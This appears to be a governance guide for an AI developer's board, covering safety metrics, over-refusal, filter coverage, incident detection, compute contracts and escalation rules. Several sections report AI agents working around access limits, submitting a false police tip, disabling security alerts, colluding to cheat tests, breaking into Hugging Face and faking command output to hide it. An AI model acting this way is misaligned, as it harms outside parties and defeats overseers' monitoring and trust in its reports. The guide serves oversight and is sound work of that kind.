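The first line should list the models that answer requests, because a list of products would not show that customers may get a different model from the one they chose. When a filter flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding app recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. For flagged requests, customers who had connected their own software to the model got a refusal by default.

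The line on what models can reach is probably the easiest for a non-specialist to use. A director who has approved spending limits for employees can ask what a model could do with $10,000 a month and access to the company's code before anybody noticed.

However, this line shows only what the company has allowed. Anthropic found that Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and had used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company calls this kind of behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish its task works around an obstacle when it should stop.

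A model can also misuse access it legitimately has. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, an office messaging service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them.

Testing before internal release may not reveal such behaviour. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use the model in tools where it could act by itself. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's published assessment, the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff were using the model and Anthropic was monitoring it. The invented developer's monitor reviews 70% of internal tasks, so it would miss anything that happened only in the other 30%.

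### No failures in 3,000 tests

Managers may want to add a reassuring line to the page, such as "no failures in 3,000 safety tests". Directors can use school algebra to work out how reassuring that result should be.

Let *p* be the true chance that the model fails in one conversation. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a perfect record is very unlikely. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

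(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,000 tests, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At 100 million conversations a day, the tests can't rule out 100,000 failures a day, though the true number could be far lower or even zero. To bring the bound down to 100 failures a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

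Few evaluators work on that scale. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published what it called the most expansive independent evaluation so far of how AI models respond to people in mental health crises. The group simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions, about 650 for each. Even if a version had no failures in 650 conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate would be nearly 0.5%.

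The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each one a hundred times, they would have 3,000 tests but learn much less than the formula implies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

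The risk also depends on the length of the conversation. Anthropic warns that a model which handles a first message well may respond badly by the fifth, because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Suppose each of the 3,000 tests was a single message, while a real conversation has ten. Even if later messages were no riskier than the first, the bound for a whole conversation would be about 1%, or a million failures a day.

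Tests may also cover only one kind of conversation. OpenAI has reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT has 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people a week, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If all 3,000 tests had simulated people like these, the 0.1% bound would apply only to them, and it would allow bad responses to up to 1,350 of them a week, assuming one conversation each. That is far fewer than 100,000 a day, but each failure could be much more serious.

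A director should therefore ask what counted as a failure. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it examined reduced safety to a pass or fail rate and ignored severity, so a rude answer could count the same as a dangerous one.

Models that recognise tests complicate the comparison further. OpenAI found, somewhat to its surprise, that models which often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the failure rates differed.

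### When refusing is the wrong answer

The page might also report how often the model refuses dangerous requests. This figure is easy to understand, and a higher number looks safer. But a company can raise it by making the model less useful to people who need help.

Anthropic's post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Those tests should show whether the model did the right thing with a particular request. In passages that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the post uses conversations about suicide and self-harm to show why refusing may be wrong. A model that refused every question on the subject could score well, but it would not support anybody or tell them where to find help. Anthropic counts turning away a person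 in crisis as a failure in its own right.

Suppose the invented developer tests two models on 200 such conversations. The person asks for dangerous information in 100 of them, and for support or for advice on helping a friend in the other 100.

| Invented result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Requests for support refused | 5 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

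If the page gave only the first row, directors would see the refusal rate rise from 96% to 100%. They would not know that the new model would give nothing to 95 people the old one would have supported. If managers' bonuses depended on that rate, they would earn more with the new model.

Anthropic recommends measuring both how readily a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The page should also show how often a model refuses to give dangerous information but still talks to the person, which these two figures don't capture. The post makes a similar point about biology and cybersecurity, where a model should usually help with legitimate work while withholding the details that would let someone do harm.

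The testers must also use the model the same way as the people they are concerned about. In separate guidance, Anthropic recommends matching a test's method of access and surroundings to the risk it is meant to measure. Testing the model without the app's filters and instructions may poorly reflect what the app's customers see.

### The traffic a filter does not cover

The invented developer's filter checks 98% of external traffic and catches 95% of the harmful attempts in that traffic. Despite these high figures, many attempts could still get through if attackers concentrate on the 2% that the filter doesn't check.

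If 1,000 harmful attempts were spread evenly across all traffic, the filter would check 980 of them, catching 931 and missing 49. The other 20 would never reach the filter, so 69 attempts, or 6.9%, would succeed.

Now suppose half the attackers have discovered the uncovered 2%. Their 500 attempts all get through. The filter checks the other 500 and misses 5% of them, which is 25. This time 525 attempts succeed, or 52.5%, although the two figures on the page are the same as before.

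Attackers have a reason to look for traffic the filter doesn't cover, so directors shouldn't assume that attempts are spread evenly. Directors can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money. If engineers improved the filter until it caught 99% of the attempts it checked, 50.5% of all attempts would still get through in the second case. If they extended the existing filter to all traffic, 5% would get through.

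Coverage can look nearly perfect while a large group of people has no filter, as Anthropic's contractors had none for eleven months. The invented developer's 3,000 contractors have 2 million exchanges a month. Even if each exchange counted as a conversation, they would make up less than 0.1% of the models' roughly 3 billion monthly conversations. If the filter covered everyone else, the page would show 99.9%, which somebody might round up to 100%.

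The page should list the largest uncovered routes and who can use them. An entry such as "98%; the rest is one business customer's private system and two research tools" takes little more space than the number alone, and it lets a director ask how hard it would be for a stranger to get in.

### Why more incidents may be good news

As with training runs, a rise in incidents may reflect better detection rather than worse behaviour. The number can also rise because customers are using the models more, so directors need to see it alongside the amount of use.

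In July 2026, Anthropic began searching for attacks by Claude on outside systems. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed some transcripts. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no more cases of similar or worse severity.

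Anthropic's count thus rose from zero to three to four because its staff looked harder. A board that punished managers for the increase would have given them a reason to stop looking. The wider search is fairly good evidence that few such cases remain, though Claude did much of the reading and could have missed some.

Detection times have the same problem. Suppose staff found three incidents, each two days after it happened. They then search old records and find a fourth, which happened 210 days earlier. The average detection time rises from 2 days to 54, even though the company now knows more. The page should therefore give the dates on which each incident happened and was discovered, and mark any that came from a new search of old records.

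One way to tell better detection from worse behaviour is to stage some incidents and see how many the monitors catch. OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The invented developer could stage 50 incidents every quarter:

| Invented quarter | Staged incidents caught | Real incidents found | Estimated real total |
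|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 | 20 |
| Second | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 | About 17 |

The number of incidents found rose by a quarter, but the estimated total fell. The estimate depends on how closely the staged incidents resemble real ones, which may be harder to spot. Still, it gives directors a figure to compare with the raw count.

Near misses are useful because they are usually more common than incidents and can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models had exploited various faults in the set-up of its isolated test environments, without compromising any system outside them. A board that received only a count of incidents would have seen zero. Staff may be tempted to leave near misses out because nothing happened, so a sudden fall in their number is also worth asking about.

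### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the tip, the sender might have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

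Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

If Anthropic's directors had received a page like the invented developer's at the end of each calendar quarter, the line on what models can reach could have shown the danger on 30 June, provided the test was already running or planned by then. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Even a director who didn't understand how the model works could have wondered what it might send to a government website.

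The incident would have appeared on the page for 30 September, two days after Anthropic discovered it. The police website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, had stopped the tip, though managers might still have argued that the incident was only a near miss, since no harm followed. The entry for detection time would have been more alarming than the incident. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before anybody told them it was false.

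Anthropic ended the automated test and added a further check for future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic has also built a classifier, a program that sorts events into types, to detect in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should cut detection time from weeks to moments for the events it recognises. The classifier might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because Claude was supposed to have internet access in that test.

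### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the agents' behaviour. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat in a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

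OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incident line on a quarterly page would have shown it on 30 September, ten weeks after the public found out. The page can only serve as a record of an event this serious, so directors need a faster warning.

The line on near misses might have helped much earlier. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If staff had noticed the boards by the end of June and reported them, directors would have read about them a week before the attack began. Any director could understand and question an entry such as "agents in separate tests are sending each other messages".

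A board that saw only external use would have missed nearly all of this activity. The main model involved was internal, and the investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model they identified, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

The line on what models can reach would probably have misleadingly described the agents as isolated. Anthropic made a similar mistake in its four cybersecurity incidents, when it told Claude that it had no internet access after accidentally giving it a connection. An entry that reads "isolated" should therefore include the date when someone last tested the isolation by trying to get out.

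Directors should also expect the description of an incident to change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators later found that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. These explanations require different fixes, so the page in the next report should correct the old entry as well as add new ones.

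The agents had also tried to hide their cheating. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had deliberately faked a command's output. These attempts were crude and easy to notice. But the company counts incidents partly by reading such transcripts, so an agent that became better at faking output could lower the incident count on the board's page.

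## The page on compute contracts

A compute contract gives a treasurer much more usable information than a test score does, because it has a price, payment dates, a named supplier and a signed copy in the lawyers' files. Running out of cash also means the same thing at an AI developer as at a manufacturer. Directors can therefore read this page, and combine most of its lines, much as they would a treasury report.

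The revenue forecast is the weak point because an AI developer has only a few years of sales to compare it with, while a manufacturer has many.

This is the invented developer's page, and its figures are also invented. The company starts with $20 billion in cash and spends $5 billion a year on everything except compute. It expects revenue of $12 billion, $18 billion and $24 billion over the next three years. The board requires it to keep at least $5 billion in cash.

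| Line | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute payments | $6bn | $10bn | $14bn |
| Part due regardless of use | All | All | All |
| New capacity arrives | June | March | January |
| Largest supplier's share of payments | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Five largest customers' share of revenue | 30% | No contracts yet | No contracts yet |
| Loans guaranteed for other companies | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
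| Year-end cash, on plan | $21bn | $24bn | $29bn |
| Year-end cash, revenue stuck at $8.4bn | $17.4bn | $10.8bn | $0.2bn |
| Year-end cash, next model six months late | $21bn | $21bn | $23bn |

The cash lines need only addition and subtraction. In the first year, the company starts with $20 billion, receives $12 billion, pays $6 billion for compute and $5 billion for everything else, and ends with $21 billion.

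The developer has guaranteed $2 billion of a data-centre builder's debt, which it must repay if the builder can't. The guarantee is easy to leave out because it costs nothing while the builder can pay. The treasurer should list the full amount, since the builder is most likely to fail when the developer is also short of money.

Delivery dates matter because a developer can end up with too little capacity as well as too much. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 its customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. That was a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. If a supplier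 delivers a data centre six months late, the developer may face the same choice between turning customers away and paying the higher price.

### What to count

Investors first saw a total for Anthropic's compute contracts, $895.4 billion, in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 2 November before its initial public offering. Newspapers had already printed several other totals, most of which were reasonable but measured different things.

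| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $320.0bn | The filing's table of contractual obligations, nearly all of it purchase commitments |
| At least $518bn | Expected spending over ten years, from an earlier confidential draft |
| $782bn to $807bn | The contracts named in the October filing, added up by journalists |
| $895.4bn | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September |
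| $900.9bn | The same measure in the next amendment, on 10 November |
| $1,045bn to $1,070bn | The $895.4bn plus deals with no fixed amount |

The table looks like the most official source, but it gives the smallest figure, $320.0 billion. National Law Review (2026) reports that $313.8 billion of this consists of purchase commitments, which leaves only $6.2 billion for leases. Yet Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom alone come to about $161 billion. The table must therefore leave out most of that rent, probably because accountants normally record a lease only once the equipment is ready to use. A director who saw only the table would miss more than half of what the company had signed.

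The journalists' total and Anthropic's own look similar but cover partly different contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the contracts in the journalists' total. That total includes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and about $20 billion for chips from AMD, which Anthropic excludes because neither deal has a fixed dollar commitment. Without them, the named contracts come to about $637 billion. So Anthropic's total includes roughly $258 billion in deals that the journalists had not found, either because the October filing didn't describe them or because the company signed them later.

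Anthropic separately disclosed the deals without fixed amounts, at $150 billion to $175 billion. A developer's board should insist that the page do the same. If the page counted only fixed amounts, managers could shrink the total by signing contracts whose price depends on how much capacity arrives, even though the company might end up paying just as much.

Not all of the $895.4 billion is firmly committed. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of it relates to contracts that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments.

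The largest of the looser contracts is probably the one with SpaceX's AI business, for up to $120.5 billion. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. At full delivery Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, so from next spring it might owe as little as about $9 billion. Both figures are correct. Anthropic may spend as much as the larger one, but would only have to pay the smaller one if its revenue collapsed. Directors should also note that the supplier competes with Anthropic and can cancel on the same terms.

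The contracts with Google and Amazon are stricter. Anthropic owes minimum payments however little capacity it uses, and it can leave either contract only if the provider seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

On its page, the invented developer could separately list the payments it must make in any case, those it can cancel (with the notice period), and those that depend on a condition. The directors should compare the first group with the company's cash. The total of all three would look alarming but would not show whether the company could pay its bills.

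### When the payments fall due

Hindustan Times points out that Anthropic's total commitments are nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. This ratio is a weak measure of whether Anthropic can pay, because it compares payments that stretch to 2045 with money the company holds today.

The payments due in the next year are a better place to start. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts them at $69.8 billion for the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion. At the third quarter's rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion. Anthropic could therefore make the payments, but without further growth it would have to pay its staff and other bills out of savings.

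The payments get larger after that. Anthropic expects to pay nearly half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030. If that means about $440 billion, some $370 billion of it would fall between October 2027 and December 2030, or roughly $114 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup this spending. It might well do so, since quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. But growth slowed to 47% in the latest quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the one before, and the record is too short to support a confident forecast for 2030.

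The page should also define cash and date the figure. At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz, so either $112 billion or $132 billion could appear in a headline. In November, Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and planned to place another $26 billion of shares privately. Together these come to about $105 billion before fees. Press totals of $107 billion include shares that the founders sold. A board page drawn up on 30 September would have understated the company's cash two months later by around $100 billion, though the payment schedule on it would have barely changed.

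Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its spending. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports that five customers provided about 25% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion. Many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that 79% of revenue depended on how much customers used the models. A customer can switch to another developer's model in weeks, while Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until 2036.

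### What happens if revenue falls

In the invented developer's bad case, its five largest customers, who provide 30% of its revenue, all leave at the start of the first year. Revenue is then $8.4 billion instead of $12 billion, and the treasurer assumes it stays at that level.

At the end of the first year, cash is $17.4 billion, which is $3.6 billion below plan. A year later it is $10.8 billion, still more than twice the board's minimum. But in the third year the company pays $14 billion for compute and $5 billion for everything else, so its cash falls by $10.6 billion, or about $0.88 billion a month. At that rate, cash drops below the minimum in the seventh month, after falling by $5.8 billion, and is $0.2 billion at the end of the year.

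A page covering only the next two years would show no breach. The forecast should run at least until the fixed payments stop rising, even though the revenue figures become less reliable with each added year.

The directors would have more than two years to act after the customers left, far longer than they might have after a bad result in a dangerous-capability test. But their choices would be limited because they could not reduce the compute payments. If they relied on other savings, they would have to cut $2.4 billion in each of the second and third years to stay at the minimum. That is almost half of the company's other spending, which includes pay for the people who test its models and maintain its safeguards.

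If the developer had held an exit right that let it cancel $6 billion of the third-year payments, it would have ended that year with $6.2 billion and stayed within its limit. Suppliers charge more for this flexibility, as Anthropic found with its short-term computing. The board can treat the higher price as insurance and compare it with what the company would lose without the exit right.

This severe case is worth calculating because directors learn what would have to go wrong, though managers may object that five customers are unlikely to leave together. Directors can also ask for the least revenue the company needs to stay within its limit. Over the three years it needs revenue of $30 billion, an average of $10 billion a year, compared with the $54 billion in its plan.

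### How long a delay the company can afford

Suppose the developer plans to release a new model at the start of the second year, but the model fails its safety tests and the head of safety wants six months to fix it. Planned revenue grows by $6 billion a year, so starting that growth six months late would reduce revenue by $3 billion in each of the second and third years. Revenue over the three years would then be $12 billion, $15 billion and $21 billion.

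Because of the delay, the company ends the third year with $23 billion instead of $29 billion, but its cash never comes near the $5 billion minimum. If a competitor also took a tenth of the remaining revenue in those two years, the company would still finish with $19.4 billion.

The company owes the supplier six billion dollars for chips whether or not it releases the model. Somebody in the meeting will probably bring this up as a reason to release, but releasing wouldn't reduce the payment, and the company can use some of the chips for testing or research while it waits. The cost of waiting is the lost revenue.

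Fixed payments affect the decision in another way, by reducing how much lost revenue the company can survive. This table repeats the calculation for weaker markets:

| Revenue without a delay | Cash after three years | Cost of each month's delay | Longest delay within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On plan | $29bn | $1.0bn | More than 12 months |
| One third below plan | $11bn | $0.67bn | 9 months |
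| 40% below plan | $7.4bn | $0.6bn | 4 months |
| Stuck at $8.4bn | $0.2bn | – | None, limit already broken |

When revenue is 40% below plan, a six-month delay costs $3.6 billion, less than it would in a good year, but it reduces cash to $3.8 billion and breaks the limit. The directors then have a financial reason to accept a shorter repair, even though the model is just as unsafe as before.

The page should state how long a delay the company can afford, both if business goes to plan and if the market is weak. The treasurer should calculate this every quarter, before anyone knows whether the next model will pass its tests. If managers first calculate it during an argument about a release, those who want to release the model have a reason to choose a pessimistic forecast, which would make a delay look unaffordable.

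The figure is also useful when the board is deciding whether to approve a contract. Suppose managers propose another contract that adds $4 billion of fixed payments in the third year. With revenue a third below plan, the company would finish with $7 billion instead of $11 billion, and the longest delay it could withstand would drop from nine months to three. The contract papers would probably cover chips, prices and expected demand, but they should also include this change, because the directors would be giving up six months in which to fix an unsafe model.

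There is little direct evidence of how strongly such payments influence release decisions. Developers do sometimes wait despite the cost, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model in September 2026. But Anthropic's position clearly shows the pressure. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and two months later the company disclosed to investors $900.9 billion of commitments that it needs fast growth to pay for. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write these documents partly to attract investors, so the filing may not reflect what Anthropic's directors would do.

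*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a new warning in the November amendment that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, which could slow a release while compute payments are rising.

Stricter safeguards can reduce revenue without delaying anything. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint (2026). That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the first nine months' revenue. A company that can barely cover its compute payments has less reason to look for such customers.

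### When everyone weakens together

So far the invented developer has had one problem at a time. In practice, its customers, suppliers and investors could all get into trouble for the same reason.

Banks call part of this problem wrong-way risk, which is the risk that a company depends most on another party when that party is least able to pay. For instance, an oil producer might buy protection against a fall in the oil price from a bank that lends mainly to oil producers. The protection would look sound until the oil price fell and the bank's borrowers stopped repaying their loans.

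Several of Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell it chips or computing, or make the chips that others rent to it. All five joined the $26 billion private share sale, according to The Tech Portal. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Cloud platforms also resell Anthropic's models.

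Some suppliers also lend to the developer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of chip rent by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The interest is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. A page that showed only cash would omit this debt and make the notes look like a saving.

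Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. That protects Google, but it means the money is most likely to arrive when Anthropic is doing well.

The invented developer's page could easily overstate its cash. Suppose its largest supplier has promised to invest $5 billion in the third year if revenue that year reaches $20 billion, and managers add the $5 billion to every cash forecast. In the bad case, revenue that year is only $8.4 billion, so the supplier owes nothing and the developer ends the year with $0.2 billion. The page would show $5.2 billion, just within the board's limit. If the data-centre builder fails too, the developer will also owe $2 billion on the guarantee and be unable to pay it.

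So many failures at once may be more likely than managers claim, because a slump in the AI market would make each of them more likely. Suppose that in any year the main customers, the investment and the builder each have a 1 in 10 chance of being lost or failing. If these events were unconnected, all three would happen together once in 1,000 years. But suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a slump, and that each event has a 60% chance of happening in a slump and about a 4% chance otherwise. Each event still has an overall chance of about 1 in 10, but the chance of all three together is about 1 in 46, more than twenty times as high.

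Central banks have begun to worry about the same connections across the industry. On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England warned that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) adds that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year. Their debts and other commitments had passed $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, and the Bank thought these could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

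Financing is circular when a supplier invests in a developer, which then spends the money on the supplier's chips. This makes the supplier's sales look healthy without showing how much other customers want to buy. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, writes in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". A supplier's optimistic forecast of demand may therefore be based partly on the developer's own orders.

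The Bank of England warned about the financial system and did not predict that any particular developer would fail. Share prices had already fallen sharply by then, with limited effects on other markets. Suppliers who own shares in a developer also have a reason to help it through a bad year, perhaps by letting it pay late, because they would lose their investment if it collapsed. Amazon or Google could probably afford to wait, but a small cloud company that had borrowed to build its data centres might need the money on time.

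The invented developer could sensibly leave every conditional promise out of the stressed cash figure and include every guarantee. The page should also group exposures by the company behind them. In Anthropic's case, Broadcom's leases are for Google's chips. Together with Google's cloud contract, which the November amendment put at about $121 billion, they come to roughly $282 billion, almost a third of the $895.4 billion. A list of suppliers by size would show Broadcom and Google separately.

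## Setting limits and deciding what happens at a breach

The fictional developer's board could set its $5 billion cash minimum by looking at the company's bills. Its limit of 50 on the dangerous-capability test is harder to justify because nothing obvious happens at a score of 51. The directors have to start with the harm they want to prevent, and the staff have to work back from that harm to a score.

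### From a harm to a number

A board's risk appetite is the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Directors can state it in ordinary words. For example, the invented board might decide that nobody with ordinary computing skills should be able to use the company's models to help them shut down a hospital's systems. Non-specialist directors are as well placed to make that judgement as anybody else.

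OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts similarly. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks and several other dangers, the framework describes three tiers of model ability. OpenAI decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has reached a new tier.

At the invented developer, the head of safety runs a trial in which people with ordinary computing skills attack a copy of a hospital network, some with a model's help and some without. The help makes no clear difference until the model scores about 60 on the dangerous-capability test, when people with help begin to succeed more often than those without. Better tools recently raised one model's score by 6 points, so the head of safety sets the limit 10 points lower, at 50, to allow for abilities that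 the tests miss. All these figures are invented.

The head of safety proposes this limit, a separate team runs the test, and the board approves the limit. The head of training can comment but should not propose the number, because the limit could stop that person's project. Non-specialist directors can't repeat the trial, but they can see that the limit depends on two figures and ask which is less certain. Those figures explain the limit better than "industry standard", the only explanation some of Rebel's treasury clients could give for theirs.

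Colours in the report need agreed meanings, just as ratings such as "low" do. The Risk Management Association's *Community Bank Risk Management* (2023), a guide for small banks, warns that executives may define red, amber and green differently. It recommends agreeing in advance what managers must report to the board.

Some cases can't be decided by a number alone. OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold to "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is reasonable when tests are poor substitutes for real attacks, but people who want to release a model could use the same freedom to explain away a bad score. The invented board could guard against this by letting staff declare a breach at a score of 45 if other evidence worried them, but not deny one at 51. OpenAI has sometimes taken a similar approach, treating a model as over a threshold when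 it could not rule that out.

### Early warnings and hard limits

An early-warning level comes before the hard limit. When it is reached, managers must tell someone and start preparing, but this doesn't necessarily mean anyone has done anything wrong. Going over the hard limit is a breach, and some activity must then stop.

The gap between the early warning and the limit should depend on how long the company needs to respond. Suppose the invented developer needs six weeks to build and test stronger safeguards. Its score rose by 11 points last quarter, or about 5 points in six weeks. If the pace of progress doubled, as METR found it had at Anthropic, the score would rise by about 10 points in that time. The board therefore sets the early warning 10 points below the limit, at 40. The new model scored 41, so it has already passed the early warning.

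The same reasoning applies to cash. In the developer's bad case, cash falls by about $0.88 billion a month in the third year. An early warning at $8 billion would come in the fourth month, more than three months before cash drops below the $5 billion minimum. The treasurer could use that time to look for a lender.

Test scores can jump past a warning level because they rise mostly when a new model arrives. One model might score 39 and the next 52. The early warning should also apply when staff forecast that the next training run could take the score over the limit.

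OpenAI acted on an early warning in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, an older policy on severe risks, has two main levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra had reached that level. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the stricter monitoring by more than three weeks.

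### One complete rule

An escalation rule sets in advance who must be told about a warning or breach, how soon, and which activities must stop. It should also name the person or group who can let them resume, because a chief executive who can do so alone can quickly undo the rule.

This is the invented developer's rule for its dangerous-capability test. The committee is a group of three directors who oversee model safety.

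| Part of the rule | Early warning: score of 40 to 50, or a forecast above 50 | Breach: score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score that counts | The highest from any test, by staff or outsiders, with any tools | The same |
| Who declares it | The testing team, without waiting for a retest | The same |
| Who must hear, and when | Head of safety and chief executive within 24 hours; committee within three days | Head of safety, chief executive and committee within one hour; all directors within 24 hours |
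| What stops | No new training run may start | All use of the model and all further training of it, within one hour |
| What may continue | Present uses and training runs | Tests in an isolated environment |
| Who can lift the stop | The committee, once it has approved a plan for stronger safeguards | The full board, once an outside tester has checked the new safeguards |
| What the directors receive | An entry on the next quarterly page | A written account within seven days, and an entry on the next page |

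The score of 41 triggers the early warning, so the next run can't start until the committee approves a plan. A simple forecast is that the next model will score 52 to 58. The committee could ask for a smaller run, wait for the new safeguards, or let the run start on condition that staff test the model every week.

Suppose the board chooses weekly tests, and the model scores 52 halfway through the training run. The run stops within an hour. A ten-day pause would cost $30 million in idle chips. The head of training might find it hard to order such an expensive pause, but the board has already accepted the cost.

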